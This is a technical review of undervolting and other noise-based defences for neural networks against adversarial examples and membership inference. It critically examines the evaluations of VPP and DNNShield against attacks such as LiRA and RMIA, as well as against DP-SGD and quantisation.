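Neither attacker touches the device under attack. Majumdar and colleagues argue that each chip has its own error pattern, so an example made for one chip will not work on another, and the table supports this. But they propose the defence for phones and cars, and an attacker can own a phone. Someone who holds the victim's device can measure its errors with the same self-test that the manufacturer uses to set the voltage. If the errors recur in the same places, as the on-device retraining requires, the faulty model is a second fixed network whose behaviour the attacker knows.

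An attack on the device itself would look for one change that pushes both runs to the same wrong class $c$:

$$\min_{x'}\; \lVert x'-x\rVert_2 + \lambda\Big[\ell_c\big(f(x')\big) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_c\big(\tilde f(x'; r_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the original network at nominal voltage, $\tilde f$ is the retrained network with errors $r_i$, and $\ell_c$ is a penalty that is zero once class $c$ leads by the required margin. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to a successful attack relative to keeping the change small. If the errors are fixed, one sample of them is enough. Majumdar and colleagues do not report such an attack, so the 81 to 100% range measures how poorly adversarial examples transfer between chips.

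### An attack that did not converge

*DNNShield* reports a more direct test. At every step, the attack added noise that varied with the model's confidence, as the defence does, and the paper reports that it "could not converge". An attack with fixed noise also failed. However, the paper doesn't say how many samples the attack used per step. The paper that proposed the random-resizing defence had also warned that a stronger attack "may not even converge", but Athalye and colleagues later reduced that defence's accuracy to zero. An attack on a noisy model often fails because the attacker needs more samples or smaller steps.

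DNNShield's other informed attack avoids the noise by making the exact model's output on the adversarial example resemble its output on a clean picture of the wrong class. The aim is for the noisy runs to look normal too. A weight sets how much this resemblance counts. At the three lower weights, the detector caught at least 95% of the examples on VGG-16 and at least 84% on ResNet-50. At the highest weight, it caught only 39% on ResNet-50, but the average $L_2$ change had grown from 8.45 to 46.99, the pictures were visibly damaged, and only 31% of the examples fooled the unprotected network.

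This is useful evidence that a clean picture's scores are hard to imitate, but it doesn't show how well the defence works against an attacker who optimises over the noisy runs, because this attack never computes a noisy run.

### When randomness beats a fixed model

Randomness can help in principle. Suppose two networks both recognise a stop sign, and the attacker has one altered version that fools the first network and another that fools the second, but none that fools both. The attacker can always fool either network used alone. If a device picks one of the two at random for each input, the attacker has to guess which, and the device is right half the time. With ten attempts, though, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 99.9%.

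With only two classes, a short argument shows how large this advantage can be. Let $h(x)$ be the share of runs in which the noisy model answers "stop", and consider fixed rules that answer "stop" whenever $h(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For a real stop sign, let $m$ be the lowest value of $h$ that the attacker can reach within the limit. The noisy model then fails with probability $1-m$. A fixed rule fails if its threshold is at or above $m$, so a share $1-m$ of all thresholds fail. For a picture of the other class, let $M$ be the highest value of $h$ that the attacker can reach. The noisy model then fails with probability $M$, and a share $M$ of all thresholds fail.

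The average robustness of the fixed rules over all thresholds therefore equals that of the noisy model, so at least one fixed rule is at least as robust as the noisy model. A random mixture can be more robust than every network in it, but not more robust than the best fixed rule that uses the same runs. Applying that rule takes many runs per picture, because $h(x)$ has to be known accurately.

The evidence conflicts on whether real random defences owe their robustness to randomness. Lucas and colleagues fixed the random seed in three of them, and two stayed about as robust as before. The robustness of the third, DiffPure, fell from 88% to 67% under AutoAttack's version of PGD, but recovered to 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns. They conclude that most of the protection does not come from randomness.

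Later attacks weaken the conclusion for DiffPure. Liu and Wei cite one evaluation that put its robust accuracy at 46.84% with averaged gradients, and another that put it at 16.8% when the attacker knew the random numbers. On those figures, about 30 of the 47 percentage points depend on keeping the random numbers secret. Undervolting has an advantage here if its errors are new on every run, because there is no seed for the attacker to learn, but not if the chip repeats its errors.

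Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also test a version with the randomness fixed. For simulated undervolting, this only requires reusing the same seed for the injected errors. The test would show how much of SecureVolt's accuracy under attack remains when the noise doesn't change.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

A vote over many noisy runs can also earn a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise with a known spread $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common class. *DNNShield* quotes the result of Cohen and colleagues, who proved that no change with an $L_2$ size below

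$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(P_1) - \Phi^{-1}(P_2)\right)$$

can alter the answer. $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities that a noisy copy lands in the most common class and in the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap by a known amount, so the winning class can lose only a limited share of its votes.

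Nobody knows $P_1$ exactly, so the defender has to estimate a lower bound on it from the votes. Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$, every copy gives the same class, and the defender wants 99.9% confidence. After $n$ runs, the lower bound on $P_1$ is $0.001^{1/n}$, and $P_2$ is at most $1 - 0.001^{1/n}$.

| Runs, all in agreement | Lower bound on $P_1$ | Guaranteed $L_2$ radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
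| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Ten runs that all give the same prediction guarantee practically no robustness, and even 100 don't guarantee it for changes as large as the CIFAR-10 benchmark limit, an $L_2$ size of 0.5. An $L_\infty$ change of 8/255 can have an $L_2$ size of 1.7, which is too large for a guarantee at this noise level.

Islam and colleagues cite the work on smoothing as proof that random noise makes networks more robust, and present undervolting as a practical source of such noise. But the guarantee that smoothing provides doesn't apply to undervolting. It assumes that the noise is in the picture, while undervolting causes errors in the arithmetic inside the network. It also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every picture, but hardware errors depend on the numbers being multiplied, so an attacker who alters the picture also alters the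 errors. Finally, it requires a known distribution and a vote over many noisy copies of the picture. The operator doesn't know the distribution of the hardware errors, which drifts with temperature, and SecureVolt classifies each picture only once.

A chip that repeats the same errors would lose the guarantee for another reason. Lucas and colleagues point out that fixing the seed voids the guarantee, because the attacker can then optimise against the known noise. In their tests, attacks on the fixed-seed version did no better once the vote included at least five copies, but this result covers only one attack and is not a proof.

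An operator who can do a hundred runs per picture can get the guarantee at nominal voltage by adding the Gaussian noise in software and using a network trained with such noise.

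## Adding errors at inference to hide who was in the training data

Membership inference works because most networks are more confident about the records they trained on. VPP, which Islam and colleagues presented at the HOST hardware security conference in 2023, is the main published attempt to hide this difference by undervolting. It adds errors only when the network runs, without changing the trained weights, so an operator can apply it to a finished model.

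### Noise in the first few layers

VPP represents the hardware errors as Gaussian noise with spread $\sigma$, which each noisy neuron adds to its weighted sum before it applies the activation function. Only the first $d$ of the network's $n$ layers are noisy, and the rest compute exactly:

$$\tilde F(x) = \ell_n \circ \dots \circ \ell_{d+1} \circ \tilde\ell_d \circ \dots \circ \tilde\ell_1(x)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is layer $i$, a tilde marks a noisy layer, and the data pass through the layers from right to left. The operator chooses $\sigma$ and $d$. Islam and colleagues tried values of $\sigma$ up to 0.3 in up to five layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Raising either setting made the attack less accurate but also lowered clean accuracy, which ranged from about 80% to about 10%.

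The noise is meant to make the model's confidence on members and non-members overlap so much that an attacker can't tell them apart. A made-up example shows the possible downside. Suppose the attacker sees the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. This margin averages 6 on members and 4 on non-members, with a spread of 2 around each average. The attacker's best rule is to call every record with a margin above 5 a member. The table shows the effect of adding noise to the margins.

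| Spread of the noise | Attack accuracy | Model's accuracy on non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 98% |
| 2 | 64% | 92% |
| 13 | 53% | 62% |

To hide membership, the noise has to be large compared with the differences between records. Noise that large also exceeds most of the margins, which lowers accuracy. The loss would be smaller if all the margins were larger.

### What ran on the chip

All the privacy results come from software that adds this noise. Islam and colleagues used the FPGA only for the accuracy curves of three image networks, and they report no FPGA runs for the two networks they trained on shopping and hospital records.

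A chip that followed the design exactly would run the first $d$ layers at reduced voltage and the rest at nominal voltage, switching voltage twice for every input. Islam and colleagues do not describe doing this on the board. The simplest alternative, undervolting the whole run, would also cause errors in the layers that the design keeps error-free.

### Searching for the two settings

The search minimises two quantities at once:

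$$V = |a - 0.5| \qquad \text{and} \qquad L = 1 - A$$

where $a$ is the attack's accuracy and $A$ the model's clean accuracy. An attack accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The formula uses the absolute value because an attacker who is right only 40% of the time can reverse every answer and be right 60% of the time.

Islam and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Start with a set of pairs ($\sigma$, $d$), and measure $V$ and $L$ for each.
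2. Keep the pairs that no other pair beats on both measures. These form the Pareto front.
3. Combine the surviving pairs and change them at random to make new ones.
4. Repeat until the results stop improving, then choose the pair on the front with the lowest $V$.

The last step ignores clean accuracy. Taken literally, it would choose the noisiest network allowed, even one that guesses at random. Islam and colleagues say they look for the highest noise under an accuracy constraint, but they give neither the constraint nor the upper limits on $\sigma$ and $d$. They also don't say which attack supplied $a$, or whether they used separate records for the search and the final test. If they used the same records for both, the final results are probably a little too good.

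The search yielded $\sigma = 0.01$ for three of the four datasets and $\sigma = 0.1$ for the hospital records. The resulting settings added noise to three layers in the networks for shopping and hospital records, and to four in the two image networks.

### The reported results

Purchase100 holds 197,324 shoppers' records, each listing which of 600 products the person bought. Texas100 holds 67,300 hospital records. The group trained AlexNet on the third dataset, CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on the fourth, CIFAR-100. The attacker can query the model, already knows half of its training records and an equal number of records it wasn't trained on, and tries to work out which of the remaining records were in the training data.

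Three of the attacks use the model's scores. One applies a threshold to the loss, another trains a classifier on the confidence and the loss, and the third trains a neural network on the raw scores. The fourth, a label-only attack, uses just the predicted class. The label-only results are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. The table shows percentages before and after the noise, and guessing would give 50 in each attack column.

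| Dataset | Loss threshold | Confidence and loss | Raw scores | Label-only (AUC) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 63.6 → 53.2 | 77.1 → 53.3 | 62.2 → 50.2 | 68.5 → 54.4 | 83.2 → 81.6 |
| Texas100 | 76.2 → 52.4 | 76.2 → 53.6 | 72.0 → 50.1 | 67.1 → 54.5 | 52.6 → 51.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.6 → 51.9 | 78.1 → 51.9 | 66.5 → 50.8 | 85 → 54.6 | 87.5 → 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.3 → 53.4 | 77.5 → 53.4 | 67.1 → 50.6 | 75 → 54.8 | 77.0 → 75.2 |

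VPP thus brings every attack close to guessing and costs 1.6 to 2.4 points of clean accuracy. This is far better than the made-up example would suggest, and a very simple attack gives another reason for doubt. The attacker calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this attack's accuracy is

$$a = \frac{1 + A_{train} - A_{test}}{2}$$

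where $A_{train}$ and $A_{test}$ are the model's accuracy on its training records and on new ones. Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, trained undefended networks on Purchase100 and CIFAR-100 with the same clean accuracy as VPP's, and both classified 99.98% of their training records correctly. If VPP's networks did about as well and the noise barely changed that, the simple attack would be right 59% of the time on Purchase100 and 62% on CIFAR-100.

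For the simple attack to do no better than the 53.4% reported for CIFAR-100, the noise would have to cut accuracy on training pictures to about 82% while lowering accuracy on new pictures by only 1.8 points. That would be strange, because training pictures usually have larger margins, so noise should flip fewer of their predictions. Islam and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training records.

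The attacks may have been weak. The paper describes the loss-threshold attack as the simple attack above, but that attack could be right at most 56% of the time on the undefended AlexNet, and the reported figure is 66.6%. The paper also describes collecting the attack classifiers' training data from the target model before it was protected. If the experiment ran that way, the classifiers were trained on exact outputs and tested on noisy ones. An attacker who knew of the defence would train them on noisy outputs.

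### The defences it competes with

Islam and colleagues compared VPP with five software defences, four of which change how the model trains.

DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) limits the influence of every training record. At each step it scales down any record's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the total. Adversarial regularisation trains an attack classifier alongside the model and penalises the model whenever that classifier succeeds. DMP uses a public dataset to transfer what the model has learned to a new model, so it doesn't suit fields such as healthcare, where public data may not exist.

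SELENA, from Tang and colleagues, needs no public data. It trains 25 models of the same design on overlapping subsets of the training data, with each record missing from the subsets of ten models. To label a training record, it averages the predictions of the ten models that never saw it, so the label looks like a prediction for a non-member. A final model then trains on these labels, and the operator can delete the other 25. Tang and colleagues proved that an attack that queries the 25 models together only once, using the record itself, does no better than guessing, and that the final model largely keeps this protection under certain assumptions. Training on CIFAR-100 took 29.6 hours when the models trained one after another, compared with 1.8 hours for an undefended network.

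Like VPP, *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) works on an already trained model. It uses adversarial examples as a defence. The defender trains an attack classifier, then looks for a small change to the model's confidence scores that leaves this classifier unable to decide whether an input was in the training data. MemGuard applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set limit, and never changes the predicted class.

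The table gives Tang and colleagues' results for Purchase100. The last column comes from *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), which separately measured how many members the best attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

| Defence | What it changes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy of the best attack | Members found with few false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 83.2% | 67.3% | 14.4% |
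| MemGuard | The scores it returns | 83.2% | 65.8% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial regularisation | The training objective | 78.5% | 57.4% | 2.9% |
| SELENA | The labels the final model trains on | 79.3% | 54.3% | 0.8% |
| DP-SGD | The gradients during training | 56.0% | 52.8% | 0.3% |

Both tests rank the defences in the same order. On this dataset, VPP reports 81.6% clean accuracy and 53.3% for the best score-based attack, which would make it the best compromise of all, but the comparison is not like for like. VPP's clean accuracy figures for SELENA match Tang and colleagues' on all three datasets that both papers used, although VPP's networks for Purchase100 and Texas100 have more layers. For CIFAR-100, VPP's table lists SELENA at 55.1% and 54.0% under two score-based attacks, but these are Tang and colleagues' figures for their best single-query attack and their best label-only attack. VPP's label-only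 comparison also seems to reuse Tang and colleagues' attack accuracies as AUC values. If anything, this makes the rival defences look better, since an attack's AUC is normally at least as high as its best accuracy. A gap of one or two points between VPP and SELENA therefore means little.

Islam and colleagues also say that VPP's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 8.68% higher than MemGuard's. This can't be right if MemGuard works as designed. MemGuard is meant never to change the predicted class, so it should keep the undefended model's accuracy of 87.5%, which is higher than VPP's 85.1%.

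### What a guarantee adds

DP-SGD is the only defence in the comparison with a mathematical guarantee for every training record against any attack. For two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models, a training procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of training any given model. An attack can therefore correctly flag members at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as often as it wrongly flags non-members. (DP-SGD's guarantee also adds a tiny term to this bound, which is left out here.) VPP's comparison uses $\varepsilon = 4$, which makes the factor about 55, so an attack that wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand can find at most 5.5% of the members.

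At this setting the guarantee is loose, because it allows an overall attack accuracy of up to 98%. Tang and colleagues measured 52.8%, so most of the protection they saw is not covered by the guarantee. Clean accuracy was 27 points lower on Purchase100. In VPP's comparison, DP-SGD also lowered accuracy by 35 points on CIFAR-10.

The guarantee covers the trained weights and therefore everything anyone computes from them, including the answers to any number of queries. VPP has no such guarantee. It uses the weights of the undefended model, with whatever they memorised, and only the noise hides this from an attacker. Islam and colleagues assume that the attacker can only send queries, but on a phone or a camera, someone who can set the voltage back to nominal can run the model without the defence.

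### Why label-only attacks matter

Hiding the confidence scores does not stop membership inference. An attacker who sees only the predicted class can alter a record step by step until the class changes, as HopSkipJump does, and measure how much the record had to change. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so they usually need a larger change. Another label-only attack sends shifted, rotated or mirrored copies of a picture and counts how many the model still classifies correctly.

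MemGuard cannot affect either attack because it never changes the model's predicted class. The label-only attack therefore does about as well against MemGuard as against no defence, with an AUC of 68.2% compared with 68.5% on Purchase100, and 85% in both cases on CIFAR-10.

VPP adds noise before the network computes its scores, so the noise can change the predicted class. Near the decision boundary, the prediction varies from run to run, so the attacker's measurement of the distance to the boundary is imprecise. In Islam and colleagues' simulations, the distances for members and non-members overlapped heavily with the noise on.

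The defence has to be able to change the label, and where the noise enters is probably less important than they suggest. Noise added directly to the scores would also disturb a label-only attack if it could change which class comes first, but MemGuard rules this out to keep clean accuracy intact. To resist these attacks, any defence that works only at inference has to return a different label some of the time, which is why VPP loses some accuracy and MemGuard loses none. As with every noisy defence, an attacker can weaken the blur by sending each query several times.

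### Does low precision do the same job?

Rounding a network's numbers to fewer bits, which is far more common than undervolting, also introduces errors into its arithmetic and saves energy. Islam and colleagues listed it as a privacy defence in their 2024 survey of hardware support, but later tests with stronger attacks mostly contradict this.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Bits for Privacy*, rounded the weights of trained ResNet-18 networks and attacked them with LiRA, using 64 shadow models. They measured the share of training examples the attack identified while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand. On CIFAR-100, it identified about 38% of the full-precision network's training examples, and 4-bit weights made little difference. With 2-bit weights from a rounding method called AdaRound, it still identified 22%. The share fell to 0.3% only when each weight was limited to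 three values (about 1.58 bits), which also reduced clean accuracy from 70.2% to 62.4%.

A less drastic version may be possible. A different rounding method kept accuracy at 67.6% with three-valued weights. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, keeping the last layer at higher precision recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, and the attack still found few members.

In *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Fu, Li and Wang (2026) ran eight attacks on networks rounded by six methods. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the strongest attack was right 89.0% of the time at full precision. At 4 bits, it was right 83.9% to 88.5% of the time with five of the methods and 78.5% with the sixth. At 2 bits, most attacks did no better than guessing, but two of the methods also reduced the networks' own accuracy to about 1%, which is chance level for 100 classes.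 The 2-bit networks in *Bits for Privacy* probably stayed usable because Zhang and colleagues rounded only the weights, whereas Fu, Li and Wang also rounded the intermediate results.

The one exception at 4 bits was a MobileNetV2 trained on CINIC-10, another set of small pictures. The best attack on it fell from 79.0% to between 55.0% and 67.7%, depending on the method. The 4-bit rounding brought MobileNetV2's confidence on members and non-members closer together but left the gap in ResNet-18 almost unchanged, which explains the difference between the two networks better than clean accuracy does. An operator who uses undervolting could check for the same effect by plotting the two confidence distributions, without training an attack.

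In *CompLeak*, Li, Gao and colleagues found that a compressed copy of a model can make membership inference easier for an attacker who can also query the original. When they attacked each version separately, eight-bit networks leaked about as much as the originals. But a compressed copy responds differently to members and non-members, and an attacker with access to both versions can use the difference. For a VGG16 network, an attack was right 56.7% of the time on the original and 52.9% on a copy with 90% of its weights removed. With the outputs of both, it was right 79.9% of the time. Li and colleagues did not test undervolting, but a device that lets users see the outputs of both the exact and the faulty model could have the same problem.

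### Other sources of noise since VPP

Three of VPP's four researchers tried the same idea with analogue memory in a two-page conference paper, *Harnessing ML Privacy by Design Through Crossbar Array Non-idealities* (Islam, Dutta and colleagues, 2024). They report that the memory's imperfections greatly reduced the success of four membership attacks, and that ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 lost up to 2.8% accuracy. That trade-off is similar to VPP's, and the same simple attack would be a good test of this defence.

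*Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) is a software defence that sets the noise for each query, adding it only when the model is very confident, because those predictions reveal the most about membership. It kept accuracy close to the undefended model's on two image datasets and one text dataset, and its tests included the LiRA attack. Like DNNShield's noise, this noise would be hard to produce by undervolting.

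Liu, Gong and Das, in *Two Birds with One Stone*, did obtain a differential privacy guarantee from low-voltage hardware, though for stored data and not for a model's answers. Lowering the voltage of a memory chip makes some of its cells fail. If bit $i$ of a stored value lands in a failed cell with probability $f_i$, and the chip then returns a random bit, the value is private with

$$\varepsilon = \sum_i \ln\frac{1-\tfrac12 f_i}{\tfrac12 f_i}$$

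With $f_i = 0.5$, each bit adds 1.1 to $\varepsilon$, so an 8-bit number has an $\varepsilon$ of about 9. A CIFAR-10 picture has 24,576 bits, which would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 27,000, far too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

Low voltage alone is not enough for a guarantee, because a failed cell on a real memory chip always returns the same value, and every cell that fails at one voltage also fails at any lower one. An attacker who maps the failed cells can work out which bits to ignore. Liu and colleagues therefore added a circuit that shuffles the bits before storage and a random bit generator that supplies the output of every failed cell. The low voltage saves power and determines which cells fail.

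## Testing whether the privacy protection holds

Islam and colleagues ran four attacks against VPP, and all of them performed close to random guessing. But they adapted only one attack to the noise, and none of the four was designed to find the records that a model exposes most. The paper also doesn't report the model's accuracy on its own training records, which would be the easiest check.

### The gap test

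This test uses the simple attack described earlier, which calls every correctly classified record a member and so profits from any gap between training and test accuracy. If a paper's reported attack accuracy $a$ is the best an attacker can do, training accuracy can't be higher than

$$A_{train} \le A_{test} + 2a - 1$$

On Texas100, VPP reports $a$ = 52.4% for the loss-threshold attack and a test accuracy of 51.0%, so training accuracy can be at most 51.0 + 4.8 = 55.8%. The table repeats this calculation for two other datasets. Its last column shows results from Tang and colleagues for comparable undefended networks.

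| Dataset | Test accuracy with VPP | Loss-threshold attack | Highest possible training accuracy | Training accuracy, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 81.6% | 53.2% | 88.0% | 99.98% |
| Texas100 | 51.0% | 52.4% | 55.8% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% | 53.4% | 82% | 99.98% |

On Texas100, the noise would have to lower accuracy by at least 23 points on training records but only 1.6 on new ones. The real difference may be larger, because VPP's network probably overfitted more than Tang and colleagues' network. Before the defence, the loss-threshold attack on VPP's network was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 66.0% for Tang and colleagues' best attack. If the training accuracy of VPP's network started near 100%, the noise would have lowered it by 44 points.

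One of two possible explanations for such a one-sided loss is that the noise undoes memorisation in particular. A network with 79% training accuracy and 53% test accuracy gets about 53 of every 100 training records right by generalising and another 27 or so by memorising them. The noise would have to spoil all but about 5 of those 27 answers and only one or two of the other 53. This is possible if memorised records, like adversarial examples, sit in small regions that noise easily pushes them out of. But VPP's own measurements on undefended networks point the other way, because members needed a much larger change than non-members before their label changed.

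The other explanation is that the attack is weak. Suppose the attacker sets the loss threshold on the exact model, and the noise then raises the loss on every record. Most members' losses now exceed the threshold, so the attack labels nearly every record a non-member. Its accuracy drops towards 50% because half of the test records are non-members. An attacker who reset the threshold using noisy outputs would regain some of the lost accuracy.

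The gap attack is crude, but it can beat more sophisticated attacks. *SoK* (Niu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 attacks, and its figures for CIFAR-100 imply that the gap attack was right 85% of the time, compared with 79% for an attack that used a trained neural network. To apply the test to VPP, an operator only has to run the training records through the noisy model and count the right answers. A small gap rules out only this attack.

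### Asking the same question many times

If the noise is new on every run, the average of $n$ answers has a noise spread $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller than a single answer. In the earlier made-up example of a membership attack, noise with a spread of 13 cut the attack's accuracy from 69% to 53%. Averaging reverses this:

| Queries per record | Remaining noise spread | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 53% |
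| 20 | 2.9 | 61% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 69% |

Islam and colleagues tested an attacker who sends each record $n$ times, averages the raw scores, the probabilities and the loss separately, and trains a classifier on the three averages. Unlike the other attacks, this one learns from noisy outputs. They tried nine values of $n$ from 20 to 10,000.

They show the results only as curves of attack accuracy. According to the text, accuracy rises with the number of queries, but the gain "is not significant" and levels off for most models after 10,000 queries. They tried no more than 10,000, so the experiment can't show what happens beyond that. The curves also start at 20 queries, where averaging has already removed more than three-quarters of the noise. In the made-up example, the attack gains only 3 points between 100 and 10,000 queries because it has already recovered almost everything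 by 100. A flat curve is therefore a good sign for the defender only if attack accuracy stays low.

The paper's introduction claims that VPP still provides roughly ten times the privacy at low false-positive rates under this attack. The paper gives no evidence for this, neither a true-positive rate for the averaging attack at any false-positive rate nor a curve from which to work one out. The introduction also calls the attack significantly more efficient than existing ones, but the experiment section says its accuracy was not significantly higher than theirs.

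They also did not adapt the label-only attack, although noise makes the predicted label more informative. An exact model gives a record the same label every time, but a noisy one changes the label more often when the margin is small, so an attacker can estimate the margin by submitting the same unaltered record repeatedly and counting the changes. With a noise spread of 1, a record with a margin of 1 gets a different label in about 160 of 1,000 runs, and a record with a margin of 2 in about 23.

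### What averaging recovers

The average converges to the mean output of the noisy model, which differs from the output of the exact model because the layers after the noise are not linear. Take a neuron that turns negative numbers into zero and whose weighted sum is exactly 0. Without noise it outputs 0. With noise of spread $\sigma$, half of the runs give a positive number and the other half give 0, so the mean output is

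$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\alpha)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

More queries don't remove this difference. In general it grows with the variance of the noise and the curvature of the function that follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(u+\alpha)] \approx f(u) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 f''(u)$$

At VPP's settings, the difference between the mean output and the exact one is probably small. The networks for shopping and hospital records use the tanh function, which maps its input to the range from −1 to 1. For a weighted sum of 1, a neuron's mean output differs from the exact one by about 0.4% at the larger of VPP's two noise levels, $\sigma = 0.1$, and by a hundred times less at $\sigma = 0.01$. Later layers could amplify the difference, most of all for a record in a small pocket, where the noise usually changes the answer and therefore the mean.

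Any lasting protection has to come from this difference. With enough queries, an attacker can average out the noise and look for traces of membership in what remains, a fixed function that is the mean noisy model. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact model and can train the attack on averaged noisy outputs, as Islam and colleagues did. If an undervolted chip repeats the same errors for the same input, averaging doesn't help, but the function is already fixed, so one query per input is enough.

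### Storing one answer per input

The obvious reply is to give the same answer whenever an input is repeated. MemGuard, the defence from Jia and colleagues that alters only the confidence scores, does this without storing anything. It hashes the input to a number that is always the same for that input, then uses the number to start the random number generator. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the hash function and the generator can compute the same random number. Mixing a secret key into the hash would prevent that.

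An undervolted chip's errors can't be reproduced from a seed, so the operator would have to store the answers to repeat them. For 100 classes, a 32-byte hash and the probabilities take about 430 bytes, so a million answers take about 430 megabytes. That is manageable for a server but less so for a small device.

Attackers can get round stored answers in several ways. Changing one pixel by one step produces a new hash and fresh noise, so querying 100 nearly identical copies of a picture works almost as well as querying 100 identical ones would if answers weren't stored. Tang and colleagues describe the same weakness in the first stage of SELENA, which checks whether a query exactly matches a training record and fails if the attacker adds a little noise to the record. Rounding inputs before hashing them only forces the attacker to make slightly larger changes. Strong attacks already query altered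 copies. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* uses 18 shifted and mirrored versions of each picture, and averaging 18 independent draws would cut the noise roughly fourfold. If the same model runs on many phones, an attacker can also get a separate answer from each phone.

*Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* assumes that attackers cannot frequently repeat identical queries, because commercial services log or limit them. It concedes that averaging the responses would otherwise approximate the original scores. Limits have to be very strict to help. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service once accepted, an attacker could send 20 queries in less than a second and 10,000 in under six minutes.

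### Attacks that judge each record separately

The attacks used against VPP apply one rule to every record, although high confidence is weak evidence of membership for an easy record and strong evidence for a strange or mislabelled one. LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, takes this into account by comparing the target with shadow models, also called reference models:

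1. Train many reference models, 256 in most of their experiments, so that each record is in the training data of half of them.
2. Record each model's probability $p$ for the correct class and convert it to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. For each record, fit one bell curve to the models that trained on it and another to the models that did not.
4. Query the target model and divide the height of the first curve at the observed value by the height of the second:

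$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\phi_{obs}\mid \mu_{in},\sigma_{in}^2)}{p(\phi_{obs}\mid \mu_{out},\sigma_{out}^2)}$$

5. Call the record a member if $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose all the curves have a spread of 1 and the target gives two records the same value, $\phi$ = 6, so a loss threshold would treat them alike. For the first record, models that trained on it average 6 and the others average 1, so $\Lambda$ is about 270,000. For the second, models that trained on it average 6.5 and the others average 6, so $\Lambda$ is about 0.9.

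RMIA, from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2024), needs far fewer reference models. It divides the target model's probability for a candidate record by the average probability that the reference models give it. If the target gives 0.9 and the reference models average 0.3, the ratio is 3. It then computes the same ratio for many random records from the population. The candidate's score is the share of these random records whose ratios are smaller than its own by at least a chosen factor.

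With a single reference model on CIFAR-100, RMIA found about ten times as many members as LiRA without any false alarms. Zarifzadeh and colleagues write that RMIA is stronger however many reference models the attacker trains. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* disputes this for attackers who can train more than 128, citing a comparison in which LiRA found substantially more members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A tester can run both attacks on the same reference models.

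### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first reliably identifies any members. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members that the attack finds, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less.

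Measured this way, a loss threshold is almost useless. On a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, it was right 60% of the time overall. Its guesses should be most reliable for the 1% of records with the lowest loss, but only 48% of those were members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified none of the members, a neural-network attack in the style of Shokri and colleagues identified 0.3% of them, and LiRA identified 8.4%. On CIFAR-100, LiRA identified 27.6% at the same false-positive rate.

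The loss threshold and trained classifiers used to test VPP would probably have identified almost no members with confidence even on the undefended networks, so their failure against VPP is weak evidence that it protects privacy. RMIA came after VPP, but LiRA had been public for more than a year when VPP appeared in 2023, and Islam and colleagues did not use it. Half of their datasets are also poor tests. Carlini and colleagues call Purchase and Texas toy datasets that are too simple to be meaningful privacy benchmarks.

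### The most exposed record

Even a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is an average over all members, so it can hide the exposure of a few. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence that reveals only whether one particular person's record was in the training data. With 50,000 records, this defence passes the usual evaluation almost perfectly, although that person has no privacy.

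Real networks behave a little like this. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models to measure each picture's risk separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 4% of members overall, but it detected the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. The most exposed pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land.

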